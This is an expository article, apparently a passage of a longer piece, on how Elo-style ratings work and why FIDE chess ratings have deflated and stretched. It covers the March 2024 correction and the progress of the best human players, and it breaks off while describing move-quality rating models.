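# How fast machines and humans improve at games and other tests of skill

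## What a skill rating measures

A skill rating is a number that summarizes a player's results against other players of the same game. Chess federations have kept ratings since about the middle of the twentieth century, Go associations and Go servers keep their own, and people who test game-playing programs, usually called engines, rate them by closely related methods. Few other skills have decades of scores for both people and machines at the same task. Both have improved, but we need a unit that fits both to say which improved faster and by how much. The rating point seems like the natural choice, though whether it works depends on what a rating point is.

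### Elo's two formulas

Most ratings in use descend from the system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess in the late 1950s. The US Chess Federation took it up in the early 1960s and the International Chess Federation, FIDE, in the 1970s, according to *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025). A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half and a loss as 0. The expected score is the share of points that a player should take from a given opponent, and in Elo's system it depends only on the gap between the two ratings:

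E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Ra − Rb)/400))

In the Elo system, a player's expected score is E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. When the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and E is 0.5. A 200-point lead gives 1/(1 + 0.316), or 0.76, and a 400-point lead gives 0.91.

The formula is simpler when written as betting odds. E/(1 − E) equals 10^((Ra − Rb)/400), so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one and a 200-point lead means about 3.16 to one. Adding rating gaps multiplies the odds. If A beats B four times for every loss, and B does the same against C, then A should beat C sixteen times for every loss, or 94.1% of the time. This multiplication is an assumption about how skill works. *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (Labelle, 2016) instead uses a bell curve, apparently Elo's original suggestion, and gets 95.4% for the same example. The two curves differ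 mainly at large rating gaps, where results are scarce.

The 200 and the 400 come from convention and rounding. The University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of lecture notes, says that the US federation already sorted its members into classes 200 points wide. Elo wanted a player one class above an opponent to score 75%. That requires an exponent of 0.477, but he used 0.5 (200/400), which gives 76%. FIDE's rating regulations (2023) describe the scale as "an arbitrary one".

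The second formula moves the rating after a game:

R' = R + K(S − E)

S is the actual score, and K, the K-factor, sets how far one result can shift the rating. Suppose a player rated 2000 meets a player rated 1800 and both have K = 20. The favourite's expected score is 0.76, so after a win the favourite gains 20 × (1 − 0.76) = 4.8 points and the opponent loses 4.8. The favourite loses 5.2 points after a draw and 15.2 after a loss. If the favourite wins 76 of a hundred games and loses 24, the results match the expected score, so the gains and losses come to about 364.8 points each and both ratings end roughly where they began.

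FIDE sets K at 40 for newcomers and most juniors, 20 for other players below 2400, and 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400. These values are a compromise, because a large K lets a few recent events swing the rating too much and a small one makes it trail behind real changes in play, as *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, in the magazine Chance, points out. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (Cortez and Tossounian, 2026) proves that even when nobody's skill changes, ratings keep wandering around their true values, with an average error that shrinks at least as fast as the square root of K. With K at 10, a master who suddenly played 200 points better, against opponents at the master's old level, would need about 56 games for the rating to rise 100 points.

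### Why a pool cannot register its own progress

The formula gives a player rated 2400 the same expected score against a 2200 as it gives an 1800 against a 1600. More generally, *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) states that results determine ratings only up to a transformation R → α + βR. The shift α cancels when one rating is subtracted from another, and the scaling β can be absorbed by changing the formula's constant of 400, so the level and unit of the ratings are both conventions. If a federation added 1,000 points to every player's rating, every prediction would stay the same.

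If every player improves by the same amount, the gaps in skill between them stay the same. Their expected scores therefore don't change, results continue to match those scores, and no rating moves. When both players in a game have the same K, the game only transfers points from one to the other, so the total across all players cannot grow.

Chess players as a group have probably improved without their ratings rising. In late 2020 a much stronger version of the free chess engine Stockfish came out, which used a neural network. Ben-Moshe and Genesove compared 3.9 million tournament games from before and after the Covid interruption and found that the share of draws had risen from about 24% to about 28%. Draws are more common between stronger players, so the increase suggests that the players had improved. Yet the median rating in those games fell from 1951 to 1928. The improvement could be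 detected only because chess games can end in draws. Go has almost no draws, so an improvement shared by all players could fail to show up in the results.

So a flat rating line for the world's best players could mean either that they stayed at the same level or that the whole field improved together. No human player is sure to stay at the same level, so there is no fixed standard to compare the others against. This is less of a problem for engines, because a tester can keep an old version, run it ten years later on the same hardware and be sure that it plays as well as it ever did. The progress of its successors then shows up as a rating gap between them and the old version.

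### Updating as results arrive, or fitting them all at once

Federations mostly update ratings as results come in. The alternative is to find the ratings that make the whole set of results most probable. The usual tool is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, on which Elo's approach is loosely based. Each player has a positive strength s, and player i beats player j with probability s_i/(s_i + s_j). Substituting s = 10^(R/400), where R is the player's rating, gives Elo's expected-score formula.

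No one can solve for all the strengths in a single step, so the fitting is iterative. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) gives a general method, and *Rating System Math*, from the Go server KGS, describes a simple version. The KGS procedure multiplies together the probabilities of every win and loss in one player's record and varies that player's rank until the product is as large as possible. It does the same for each of the other players in turn, then starts again because their opponents' ranks have changed.

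The two approaches can give different ratings for the same games. Step-by-step updating depends on the order of results. *The self-justifying Elo rating system* (Langholf, 2018) gives an example in which a player repeats one performance in two successive tournaments, gains points from the first and loses them again in the second. A joint fit with equal weights ignores order. For estimating past skill, *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella, 2023) also distinguishes filtering, which estimates today's skill from the results so far, from smoothing, which re-estimates earlier skill using later results as well. Official human ratings use filtering, which suits pairings and titles. Smoothing is better for measuring how fast a player improved, and *Whole-History Rating* (Coulom) does this by fitting each player's entire skill curve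 at once.

Most engine lists use joint fits, and a common program for computing them is Bayeselo. Coulom's *Bayesian Elo Rating* illustrates the error it corrects with an example in which A beats B, B draws with C, and C beats D. An older program, Elostat, compared each player with the average of that player's opponents and put B and C 218 points apart, although they drew their only game against each other. Bayeselo puts them 16 points apart.

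Very large gaps are harder to measure. Langholf notes that if every member of one group beats every member of another, the gap between the groups grows without limit, because the best-fitting difference is infinite. Bayeselo avoids infinities by assuming beforehand that players are fairly close in strength. Under this assumption, one win opens a gap of 82 points between two newcomers, and ten straight wins open a gap of 338. These numbers are sensible, but they depend a good deal on the assumption. Establishing a gap of 1,000 points reliably requires a series of players of intermediate strength who win some games and lose others.

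### Pools and anchors

A rating pool is a set of players linked by games against one another, directly or through common opponents. Rating differences are meaningful only within a pool, so ratings from two pools with no games connecting them can't be compared, even if the numbers look alike. According to the University at Buffalo notes, Chess.com ratings are more than 200 points higher than FIDE's overall. The same problem can occur within a single Go server. OGS's *2021 Rating and rank adjustments* (2021) explains that a member's overall rating and rating for fast games on a small board were almost unrelated, because the server had computed them in independent pools. OGS fixed this by using the opponent's overall rating in every calculation, which links the pools.

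Fitting ratings to results determines only the differences between them, so someone has to choose the level. By default, Bayeselo centres its list on zero, with half the field in negative numbers. An anchor is a player, or an average, whose value the list-keeper fixes to set the level of the other ratings. *Chess.com Computer Ratings* (2020) used the engine Ethereal as its anchor. The site entered Ethereal in a benchmark event against engines from an established list, obtained a rating of 3578 for it and derived all its other ratings from that. If Ethereal had come out at 3478, every engine on the site would have been rated 100 points lower, and the predictions would have been the same.

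Human chess ratings have no such anchor. Elo aimed for a median of 1500 among keen American club players, and the level has since depended on how federations rate newcomers. FIDE calculates a first rating from the newcomer's results plus two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800.

### Go ranks and the size of a stone

Go had a scale of skill long before anyone fitted curves to results. Beginners start at around 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu; stronger amateurs then count up from 1 dan to 7 dan, and professionals have a separate ladder of nine dan grades. Among amateurs the ranks correspond to handicaps. The weaker player places extra stones on the board before the stronger one moves, and one rank of difference should call for about one stone to make an even game. (Slightly more, strictly. The first "stone" is only the right to move first without the usual compensation to the opponent,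 worth about half a stone, and Pandanet, another server, found that one stone per rank slightly favoured the stronger side.)

A handicap stone in Go is worth more Elo points between strong players than between weak ones, even though the stone is part of the game itself. The European Go Federation's *EGF Official ratings system* gives older rules in which one rank, or one stone, equals 100 of the federation's own points, but the meaning of those points varies with strength. A player at the bottom of the scale wins 37.8% of even games against someone one rank better, compared with 26.9% at 1 dan and 19.3% at the top amateur level. By Elo's formula, one rank is therefore worth about 87, 174 and 248 points at those three levels. Strong players are more consistent, so the same head start decides more of their games.

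Even that slope may be too gentle. Labelle gathered estimates ranging from about 50 Elo points per stone on Pandanet to about 300 among professionals, and considers the American Go Association's constant of roughly 270 plainly too high for weak players. OGS chose the logarithmic formula rank = 23.15 × ln(rating/525) after running simulations over its whole history of games. Under this formula, one stone is about 66 points at a rating of 1500 and 110 at 2500. The same pattern appears in chess when advantage is measured in pawns. By Labelle's fitted curve, an extra pawn is worth about 71 points between players rated 1000 and 230 between players rated 2200.

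Correct graphs of the same progress can therefore have different shapes, depending on the unit. If a Go program gained one stone every year, from beginner to professional strength, its progress would be steady in stones but accelerating in Elo points.

### Inflation, deflation and stretching

Comparisons across years need the number to keep its meaning, and nothing in the two formulas guarantees that it will.

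Deflation means that a given rating comes to represent stronger play. Ten players of equal and unchanging strength might all be rated 1500 when a newcomer enters at 1500 and then becomes 200 points better than they are. Because the total is fixed at 16,500, the newcomer ends up near 1682 and the ten near 1482. The ten have each lost about 18 points without playing any worse, and if the newcomer then retires, those points leave the pool permanently. The European Go Federation added a small bonus to each game to offset deflation, but its *Rating System Commission* (2020) still reported signs that someone who was 2 dan in 2000 would be rated 1 dan in 2020 at the same strength. In April 2021 the federation recalculated its ratings with a new formula. According to its notice, posted in the forum thread *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*, a player at 1992 (1 kyu) moved to 2068 and could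 enter tournaments as 1 dan.

Inflation is the opposite drift, in which the same rating comes to mean weaker play. If the newcomer in the example enters at 1500 but plays 200 points worse than the others, loses until the rating reflects this, and then quits, the remaining ten end up near 1518 without having improved. Real pools have both kinds of newcomer, and their players have unequal K-factors. A junior with K = 40 who beats a master with K = 10, for example, gains four times what the master loses. It is therefore hard to tell from the rules alone which way a pool will drift.

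A rating scale is stretched when the gaps between players are larger than their results justify. For example, players 200 points apart might score 64 to 36 against each other, which corresponds to a gap of only 100 points. A scale is compressed when the gaps are too small, as when players 200 points apart score 85 to 15, which corresponds to about 300 points. FIDE's 2024 reform addressed stretching by squeezing the range from 1000 to 2000 into 1400 to 2000. A badly chosen expectancy curve alone can compress a scale. The thread *Revised European go ratings* argues that the old European formula put the favourite's odds of winning at about twice their real value, so favourites kept losing points and one grade shrank to less than 100 points. Engine lists can also be distorted. Vanthoor (2024), in *CCRL rating list*, noticed many weaker engines drop by 100 points or more in a week when the list-keepers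 had changed only the settings used to fit the ratings.

### Points per year, and why ratios mislead

A rate of improvement in points per year is the difference between two ratings divided by the years between them. A player who gains 100 points in a year should score 64% against the player they were a year earlier, provided that the scale has not drifted. Testers can check this for an engine by playing it against its year-old version. People can't play their past selves, so the evidence for them comes indirectly from games against chains of opponents who were also changing.

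A rating also depends on the list it comes from. rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year* tracks the best single-processor chess engine from 2006 to 2021 on two rating lists. It finds 585 points of progress on one and 778 on the other, or 39 and 52 points a year, for much the same programs. The site suggests that the difference may come from how the lists treat draws. This is plausible, because in the forum thread *BayesianElo or Ordo?* Bayeselo converted a 76% score with nearly half the games drawn into a gap of about 160 points, while Elo's formula gives 200.

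Rating points are even less comparable between games. Labelle shows that rating tennis players on best-of-three matches instead of single sets widens small gaps between them by half, even though their skill hasn't changed. A longer contest makes the better player more likely to win, and some games are longer contests than others. According to the University at Buffalo notes, eleven 200-point classes separate an adult beginner at chess from the world champion, while about two separate the worst and best teams in American professional football. Gaining a hundred points a year would therefore be modest progress in chess but startling in football.

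Ratios of ratings have no meaning. A grandmaster rated 2800 is not twice as good as a club player rated 1400, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Adding 1,000 to every rating changes no prediction but lowers the ratio from 2 to about 1.6, and centring the list on zero may make it negative. "Forty percent stronger" is meaningless for the same reason. Ratios of rating differences are meaningful because the shift α and the scaling β cancel out, so one player can be said to have improved three times as fast as another. This requires α and β to be the same for both players and at both dates. The players must therefore belong to one pool, or to two pools with enough games between them, and the scale must not have drifted or stretched in the meantime.

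## How a pool of human players inflates, deflates and stretches

FIDE's chess ratings have been drifting and stretching for at least fifteen years, mostly because of bookkeeping. Points enter the pool with each new player, pass between players as they win and lose, and leave when players stop competing. A given rating continues to represent the same level of skill only if the points in the pool keep pace with the players' skill.

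### What an underrated newcomer costs

Suppose an adult with an accurate rating of 1800 and a K-factor of 20 plays a teenager who is rated 1200 but plays at the strength of a 1600. Elo's formula uses the 600-point gap in ratings and gives the adult an expected score of 0.969. The real gap is only 200 points, so the adult will average about 0.76. The adult therefore loses an average of 20 × (0.969 − 0.76), or about 4.2 rating points a game, despite playing as well as ever.

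The teenager, with K = 40, gains about 8.4 points a game and needs 400 to reach 1600. If all the opponents have K = 20, they lose 200 points in total, and the other 200 are new points added to the pool because the K-factors differ. Masters with K = 10 would lose only 100, while other teenagers with K = 40 would lose all 400. These losses leave the opponents underrated, so they score better than expected in their next games and take points from other players. Among players with equal K-factors, the total shortfall doesn't shrink as more players share it.

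The arithmetic is the same whether the teenager entered the list too low or entered at the right level and then improved. A high K for juniors therefore offsets part of the deflation they cause, except when they play one another. Since 1976, Chess Scotland has corrected for games between juniors by adding points to a junior's grade before working out expected scores, so when two juniors rated 1000 draw, both gain points.

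Ageing works the other way. A player who quits at their peak takes away more points than they brought in, but one who plays on through a decline loses some of those points to opponents. The statistician Jeff Sonas, who has advised FIDE on ratings since 2009, compared players' actual and expected scores by age for games played from 2015 to 2021. His *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (2023) reported that players beat their expected scores until about the age of 29 and fell short afterwards. Those aged 35 to 37 were expected to score 55.5% but scored 53.7%. The overall level of the rating list therefore depends partly on how many players are young. About 41% of active players were under 20 in June 2026, according to the age table in ChessStats' *Top Standard Chess Players*.

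### The falling floor

FIDE's first rating list had 555 players and its July 2026 list had around 560,000, according to *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* (Howard, 2026). Much of the growth came from lowering the rating floor, the minimum rating a player needs to appear on the list. FIDE lowered it from 2200 to 2000 in 1993, then to 1600 in 2004, 1400 in 2006, 1200 in 2009 and 1000 in 2012, according to Play Magnus, a chess company.

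The rating floor affects which newcomers enter the pool, and so whether ratings inflate or deflate. When the floor was 2200, newcomers needed master-level results over a handful of games to get in. Some were masters, but others had been lucky and would then have lost their surplus points to everyone else, so the high floor probably caused some inflation. A low floor admits children who have just started to play, and they mostly take points from other players.

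In Sonas's data, 46% of first ratings from 2010 to 2013 fell between 1600 and 1899. Newcomers who started between 1100 and 1199 gained 22 points on average in their next 15 games, while those who started above 2000 lost points, and the two effects roughly cancelled. After 2015 the most common first ratings were between 1000 and 1199, where newcomers were the most underrated, and few people entered with high ratings to balance them. Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, the final report to FIDE, names the formula for first ratings as the main cause of deflation. In this account, the formula rates newcomers too low when they enter, before they have improved.

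The number of masters on the list is consistent with this. Every January from 2010 to 2024, between 20,000 and 21,000 players were rated 2200 or more, while the number below 1800 grew enormously. Some of those new players must have reached master strength in fourteen years. If a given rating had continued to represent the same strength, the number of masters should have grown.

### How far the gaps had stretched

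Because the points drained away from the bottom of the list, ratings spread out as well as fell. The clearest sign is how badly favourites did. According to *FIDE Mathematician Proposes Changes To Improve Rating Accuracy*, a Chess.com report on Sonas's first proposal, the scores of players rated about 1500 against players rated about 2100 had nearly doubled since 2012. Rating gaps were too wide even before then. From 2008 to 2012, favourites with a 400-point lead scored 87%, about four percentage points less than Elo's formula predicts.

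Over the five years before the final report, favourites with a 200-point lead scored 68%, where FIDE's table says 76%. Ten such games at K = 20 cost the favourite about 16 points. (The table differs slightly from the formula. At 400 points it gives 92% and the formula 91%, as Smerdon (2023), in *Repairing the FIDE Standard Elo rating system*, notes, and at 750 points it gives a full 100% where the formula gives 98.7%. At 200 points both give 76%, so the choice of curve cannot explain a score of 68%.)

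Players rated between 1500 and 1700 did worse than expected against weaker opponents and better than expected against stronger ones, so the errors weren't simply a matter of strong players being overrated. Sonas also found that, against opponents rated near 1400, players rated 1000 performed as if they were rated 1144, and players rated 2000 as if they were rated 1731. A published gap of 1,000 points therefore corresponded to a 587-point gap in performance. Other methods gave similar results, with real differences between 1000 and 2000 about 60% as large as published ones.

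Age alone would make favourites score less than expected, because juniors are usually better than their ratings and older players are often worse. To rule this out, after comments from the grandmaster Bartlomiej Macieja, Sonas repeated the analysis using only games from 2022 and 2023 in which both players were aged 20 to 38, a group whose results had matched expectations overall. When players from neighbouring 200-point classes met, the lower-rated player scored 34%, compared with an expected score of about 25%. A score of 34% corresponds to a real gap of about 117 points.

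Sonas then counted the classes between 1000 and 2000. A player should score 24% against someone one class higher. The players who scored 24% against opponents rated 2000 were rated about 1700, and those who scored 24% against 1700s were rated about 1390. Players scoring 24% against 1390s would have been rated about 1000, but this is an extrapolation because hardly anyone scored that badly. The range therefore contained three classes, while the ratings implied five.

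In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2024), Otto Milvang, a member of FIDE's Technical Commission, reached a similar figure from 7.67 million games in FIDE's database. To make old ratings usable, he had to shrink the gaps below 2000 by a factor that changed every month. By that formula, real gaps were 67% of published ones in January 2016 and 57% in April 2023. The percentage fell by more than one point a year, so even a comparison between two dates in the same decade needs a correction.

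### Why the elite comes last

The juniors who drain points from the pool rarely meet the world's best players, who mostly play one another in invitational events. The juniors take points from club players, who then take points from masters, who take them from the grandmasters who enter open tournaments. Each step takes time, because a group has to become underrated before it scores better than expected against the group above. Masters also have K = 10, so their ratings change slowly.

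By 2023 the effect had apparently reached players just below the top. Sonas counted 269 players rated 2600 or more in November 2020 and 234 in October 2023. Between January 2022 and August 2023, 45 players fell from the 2600s to below 2600, and only 20 moved the other way. The number of players above 2700 stayed at about 40. These counts include inactive players, so retirements do not explain the decline, although an ageing generation of grandmasters could explain some of it.

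The grandmaster Michal Krasenkow was not persuaded that anything was wrong at this level, and pointed out that the number of new grandmasters had hardly changed. FIDE awarded an average of 54.5 grandmaster titles a year in each of the periods 2002–2005, 2008–2015 and 2016–2019. But the number of players rated from 2000 to 2399 grew from about 44,000 to 66,000 between 2004 and 2019. A larger base of strong players would normally produce more grandmasters, so the steady count looks more like a sign of deflation than evidence against it. This is not conclusive, because the extra players may have been people who would never have become grandmasters.

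### The 400-point rule

Under its 400-point rule, FIDE has long counted a rating lead of more than 400 points as 400. The favourite's expected score therefore never exceeds 92%, and a win always earns a player with K = 10 at least 0.8 points. In the example of the adult and the teenager, the rule reduces the adult's average loss from about 4.2 points to 3.2.

Whether 92% is the right cap depends on how stretched the ratings are. Sonas looked at games in which the favourite was rated between 2400 and 2799 and at least 412 points above the opponent. These favourites scored more than 95% in 2010 and 2011, 94.2% in 2016 and 2017, and 92.1% in 2022 and 2023. At first, then, strong players could gain points from amateurs because of the cap. By 2022 and 2023 the cap was about right for them, but only because the ratings had become less accurate.

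In January 2022, just as the cap was beginning to fit, FIDE restricted it to one game per tournament to stop strong players from collecting easy points. Smerdon counted about 24,000 players who lost points as a result, 3.2 on average. FIDE restored the cap in full in March 2024, then withdrew it in October 2025 for players rated 2650 and above. The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura had just gained nine points from 11 wins against much weaker opponents.

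The rating table fits these mismatches poorly with or without the cap. In *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025), Sonas reports that players rated 2600 to 2799 scored 96.5% in 199 games against opponents below 2000, or about 12.5 points in 13 games. A grandmaster with that result gains about 5 rating points with the cap but loses about 5 without it, because the table then sets the expected score at 100% for the largest gaps. The cap now applies to a grandmaster rated 2649 but not to one rated 2650, so the first would gain from such a run and the second would lose, though both could once have gained equally. *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025) reports that soon after the change, Nakamura lost 3.4 rating points for scoring 5.5 out of 6 at an event in Canada.

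### The correction of March 2024

On 1 March 2024 FIDE raised the rating of everyone below 2000 by

0.4 × (2000 − R)

where R is the old rating. A player rated 1000 moved to 1400, one rated 1500 to 1700 and one rated 1950 to 1970. The order of players stayed the same, but each gap below 2000 shrank to 60% of its former size. About 350,000 players gained points, some 85% of the list, according to Svensen (2024), in *FIDE Adjusts Ratings For 350,000 Players In Major Change*. FIDE also raised the floor to 1400 and capped first ratings at 2200.

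The two imaginary draws in FIDE's formula for first ratings also date from this reform. Suppose a newcomer scores 1 out of 5 against opponents who average 1600. A 20% score puts the newcomer about 240 points below them, at roughly 1360. With the two draws, the score becomes 2 out of 7 against an average of 1657, and the first rating is about 1498. Sonas had proposed something similar more than ten years earlier, with the imaginary opponents rated 1600. FIDE's rating officials turned it down because the number seemed arbitrary, and Sonas now thinks the ratings would be in much better shape if they had accepted it.

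The correction was expected to fix only part of the problem. Ratings above 2000 were also stretched, though less, but FIDE left them alone to avoid interfering with titles. Sonas estimated that the pool was missing 110 million points and that the correction would add about 70 million. In simulations that replayed real games from 2022 and 2023 with the corrected ratings, the gap between favourites' expected and actual scores shrank by about two thirds.

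Krasenkow feared explosive inflation, but in a simulation that applied the correction in January 2017, the number of players rated 2600 or more was almost unchanged six years later. The grandmaster Keith Arkell thought the correction was too small, and the computer scientist Kenneth Regan called for more radical measures in *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023), partly because young players had kept improving during the pandemic while their ratings stayed the same.

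Milvang's objections are more fundamental because they concern what happens after the correction. The first is that the floor divides players into rated and unrated, and that the ratings just above it are unreliable. Norway's national system, which went down to 600 until 2017, had shown that a list can include much weaker players, and Milvang wanted FIDE to abolish its floor. Sonas's simulations, however, suggested that deflation would return quickly if FIDE left the lowest ratings open.

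Most players compete mainly in their own country, so each country's ratings can drift separately. The average rating was 1803 in Germany and 1298 in India, and Milvang considered it impossible to say how much of that difference was real. Applying one formula to everyone narrows the gap between the two countries but doesn't change their order.

Milvang also argued that a one-off correction does nothing about the cause of the problem, underrated juniors, who would keep taking rating points from established players as they rose. This is the hardest objection to answer, and Sonas largely concedes it. He names games between juniors as the biggest remaining weakness and suggests that FIDE may one day need something like the Scottish system.

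### What has happened since

*FIDE rating changes* (2024), an independent analysis of the first seven months, found that average ratings fell by 3 points among players aged 20 to 38 and by 7 among older players, but rose by 2 among those under 20. This is mild deflation, slower than before, though some of the change may come from players joining and leaving each group.

New players, however, were still entering with low ratings. Their average first rating was 1571. In the year before the reform it was 1331, which the correction formula converts to 1599. The two imaginary draws should have raised the average, so either the newcomers were weaker than before or their opponents' ratings were too low. The analysis attributes much of the problem to differences between countries. It compares FIDE's ratings with the Universal Rating System, an independent list that covers the past six years and includes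 faster games. Players in Sri Lanka, India, Vietnam and Uzbekistan were among the most underrated, and the best predictor of underrating was a country's share of young players. At least part of the gap between Germany and India is therefore probably artificial. But the independent list also depends on games between countries, so it may have the same problem where those games are scarce.

According to the analysis, deflation should ease in about 2027, when players under 20 should outnumber those over 38. But the example of the adult and the teenager implies that it should get worse, because more players will be taking points and fewer will be giving them back.

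The decline at the top of the list extends beyond the first few places. A rating of 2641 ranked 98th in December 2023 (İdman.biz, *Şahmatçılarımız FİDE reytinqində “20-liy”i tərk ediblər*) and 81st in January 2026 (RIA Novosti, *Непомнящий прибавил позицию в рейтинге FIDE*, 2026). The player in 100th place in November 2025 had a rating of 2628, so the rating needed to enter the top 100 fell by about 13 points in two years. The number of players above 2650 fell from about 90 in December 2023 to 69 in October 2025.

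The ratings of the very best players stayed high for longer. Magnus Carlsen, who has led the list since 2011, was rated 2830 in December 2023 and 2841 in June 2026, when the top ten averaged 2778 and the top hundred 2683. But Howard counted 35 players above 2700 in July 2026, compared with about 40 in Sonas's data from three years earlier.

We would expect this pattern if deflation were spreading upward through the ratings, but it doesn't prove that the 2024 correction failed. In Sonas's simulations, the number of players above 2600 kept falling for the first year and took about five years to stabilize. Other causes are also possible. Top players who stop competing drop out of the rankings, which moves everyone below them up without changing anyone's rating.

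FIDE changed the rules again at the start of 2026, allowing some faster games, with 45 minutes a player plus 30 seconds a move, to count towards standard ratings. Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026) reports that Carlsen lost 19 points in one month after an event that included such games, and that in December he stood at 2804, the only player above 2800. Further down the list, ratings had changed little since the summer. In June 50th place stood at 2665, and Nemzeti Sport's *Rapport Richárd őrzi a 23. helyet a sakkozók világranglistáján* (2026) gives 2663 for 52nd place. The December ratings reflect a slightly different mix of games from those of a year earlier, so Carlsen's drop is weak evidence about either his strength or the rating scale.

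### Comparing one decade with another

Deflation reached the bottom of the list long before the top, so the rating gap between them became too wide. In 2023 a player rated 2800 stood 1,800 points above one rated 1000. Correcting the lower part of the scale reduces that gap to about 1,400 points, and the real gap was probably somewhat smaller because the ratings above 2000 were stretched too. Measuring the range of human skill from an uncorrected list of that period therefore gives a result several hundred points too wide.

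Comparing elite players across decades is harder because the drift in ratings probably changed direction. In the early 1970s, only Bobby Fischer and Anatoly Karpov passed 2700. Some of the later rise at the top may come from the high minimum rating for entering the list, which let in newcomers whose lucky results had left them overrated, with points to lose to other players. More recently the pool has been deflating, though the effect reached the top players late. Applying the same yearly correction to the whole half-century would therefore be wrong for at least part of it.

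Howard finds that the mean rating of all players above 2205 has been roughly constant since the early 1980s, but this is weak evidence that the scale is stable. Most players above any cut-off are only just above it, so their mean hardly moves even when the whole list drifts. If everyone lost 50 points, the weakest would fall below the cut-off and the mean of the rest would stay about the same.

In recent years, ratings have probably understated improvement, because a player whose rating stays level in a deflating pool is getting better. The rating needed to enter the top 100 fell by 13 points from late 2023 to late 2025. If deflation caused the whole fall, a player near that level who kept the same rating improved by 6 or 7 points a year. This is probably near the upper limit, since the fall may have had other causes. Using evidence from the moves themselves, ChessBase's *The Elo ratings*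 concludes that a player in 2019 was stronger than one with the same rating in 2000.

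## How fast the best human players have improved

A child who takes up tournament chess and sticks with it can gain about 100 rating points a year for a decade. The world record rating rose by about 2 points a year between 1972 and 2014 and has not risen since. Anyone comparing human progress with that of machines therefore has to say whether they mean the progress of one learner, the average player or the best player.

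### Learners and averages

In *Playing off the curve* (2014), Gaschler, Progscha and colleagues followed 1,383 German chess players who entered tournaments between the ages of 6 and 20 and competed every year for at least ten years. Players who began at 6 to 9 gained an average of 894 rating points between their first year and their tenth, or about 99 a year. Those who began at 18 to 20 gained 270, or 30 a year, partly because they started from a higher level. By the tenth year, the younger starters averaged 1705 and the older starters 1583. The sample leaves out people who gave up sooner, who probably improved less.

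For most of these players, the best simple description was a curve in which they close a fixed share of the remaining gap to their eventual level each year. With a share of 20%, a player who starts at 1000 and is heading for 1500 gains 100 points in the first year and 80 in the second. The curve did not fit the youngest starters well. Their yearly gains grew at first, perhaps because they were also playing more games each year. Learners improve much faster than the record does because they are mostly catching up with what other people already know.

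The average player's rate of improvement is the hardest to measure. Ratings cannot show progress that all the players in a pool share, and the average rating also changes when players join or leave. *Move-by-move dynamics of the advantage in chess matches reveals population-level learning* (2012) reports that the average rating at Chess Olympiads, the main team event for countries, stayed almost constant over the decades while the spread of ratings grew fivefold. The average can stay constant even if every returning player improves, provided enough weaker newcomers join.

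The frontier rate is how fast the best performer of a given kind improves. This section covers the rate for the best human, which is the natural one to compare with the progress of the best engine.

### The record ratings

Bobby Fischer had a rating of 2785 when he won the world chess championship in 1972. Garry Kasparov raised the record to 2851 in 1999, and Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in May 2014, still the highest rating in history according to ChessBase's *Assault on the Carlsen record* (2025). From Fischer to Carlsen, the top rating rose 97 points in 42 years, or 2.3 a year. If a given rating reflected the same skill in both years, Carlsen at his peak would have scored about 64% against Fischer at his.

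The record rose unevenly. It gained only 15 points in its first 18 years, reaching 2800 with Kasparov in 1990, and then 51 in the next nine. The average rate also depends on the starting point, because Fischer was far ahead of his time. Anatoly Karpov led the list at 2695 in 1981, and over the next 33 years the leader's rating rose by 187 points, or 5.7 a year. A rate based on records is steadier than one based on the current leader's rating, but it leaves out declines because a record can never fall.

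Carlsen equalled his 2014 record in August 2019 but has never beaten it. His rating on the December 2026 list is 2804, 78 points below his peak and, according to Sportal.bg, 12 ahead of Fabiano Caruana in second place. The record has risen by an average of 1.8 points a year since 1972, including the years since 2014, in which it has not risen.

Records in sport also come in bursts. Jim Hines ran 100 metres in 9.95 seconds in 1968, a time that nobody beat until 1983, and Usain Bolt ran 9.58 in 2009. That is an improvement of 3.7% in 41 years, or about 0.09% a year. Progress in chess can't be expressed as a percentage in this way, because ratios of ratings have no meaning. A sprinter with Bolt's time would beat one with Hines's nearly every time, whereas a chess player rated 97 points below an opponent would still score more than a third of the points. Sprint times are much easier to compare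 across decades, though, because the length of a second doesn't change.

### Rating the moves instead of the results

A chess engine can apply the same standard to games from 1851 and 2011, which makes it possible to compare the move quality of players from different periods. The simplest method compares each move played with the engine's top choice. Engines measure an advantage in pawns, with 1.00 roughly equal to one extra pawn. In an example from *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), Black's move leaves Black 0.19 pawns worse off than the engine's choice would have, so the move scores −0.19. A player's average error is the mean of these losses over many moves.

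Average error compares the move played only with the best move, so it doesn't account for how much harder the best move is to find when several others look nearly as good. To correct this, Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, had the engine Rybka 3 evaluate up to 50 moves in every position. They then modelled a player as choosing each move with a probability that depends on how much worse it is than the best one.

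The model first rescales the differences, because people are less careful with small amounts when one side is already well ahead. If the best move is worth v₀ to the player and another is worth vᵢ, and neither is negative, the scaled difference is

δᵢ = ln(1 + v₀) − ln(1 + vᵢ)

Slipping from +0.20 to 0.00 thus counts as 0.18, but slipping from +2.20 to +2.00 counts as only 0.06. Two parameters then describe the player. The sensitivity, s, is smaller for players who notice finer differences, and the consistency, c, is larger for players who more reliably avoid poor moves. They turn each difference into a weight,

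yᵢ = e^(−(δᵢ/s)^c)

and the probability of playing move i is p₀^(1/yᵢ), where p₀ is the probability of the best move. The requirement that all the probabilities add up to 1 fixes p₀.

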